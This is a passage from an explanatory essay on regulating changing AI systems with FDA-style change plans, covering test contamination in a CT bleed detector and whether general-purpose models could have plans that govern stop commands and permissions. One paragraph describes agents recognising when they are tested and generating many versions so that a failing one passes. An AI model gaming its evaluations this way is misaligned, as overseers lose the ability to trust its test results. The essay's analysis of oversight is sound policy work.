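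Finally, the system must not influence its tests. A CT program cannot recognise a test scan and behave better for it, but its flags can distort the results by influencing the radiologists whose reports are used to check it. Suppose 100 patients have bleeding and the program flags 90 of them. The radiologists see the flags, confirm those 90 cases and find only four of the other ten. If the company uses their reports as the correct answers, it will count 94 cases and calculate a sensitivity of 90/94, or about 96%, when the true figure is 90%. The company can avoid this by asking radiologists who have not seen the flags to label the test scans.

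An agent has more ways to affect its results, such as recognising when it is being tested. It can also produce many candidates quickly, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. If 80 versions that should fail each had a 1 in 40 chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passed would be about 87%.

### Whether general-purpose models should have change plans

A strong reason to use such plans for general-purpose models is that developers would have to state what result would count as failing before they saw any results. OpenAI set no public pass mark before its largest training run in 2026, but a change plan would have contained one. Such plans would also give regulators an option between reviewing only the first version and reviewing every update, which they could not do for a system that changes nightly.

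The main objection is that a general-purpose model has no narrow intended use. The FDA can refuse to let a program for adults read children's scans, but a model's customers may ask it to do almost anything. A developer's plan could be so narrow that nearly every update fell outside it, or so broad that the regulator would be approving changes without knowing what they were. Sensitivity has an agreed definition, but nobody has an equally good measure of whether people can still correct a model. The United States also has no equivalent of the FDA that could reject AI developers' plans.

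These objections are convincing against a plan that covers everything a model can do, but weaker against one that covers its permissions and control mechanisms, which engineers can list. The server company might get approval to install a new model once a month if the stop command passes 30,000 trials and the list of forbidden machines still works with the approval step disabled. Any change to the stop program, new administrator right or use of an outside AI service would need a new application. The regulator would have to treat every permission not listed in the plan as forbidden until somebody had reviewed it, but would not have to predict what the next model will be able to do.
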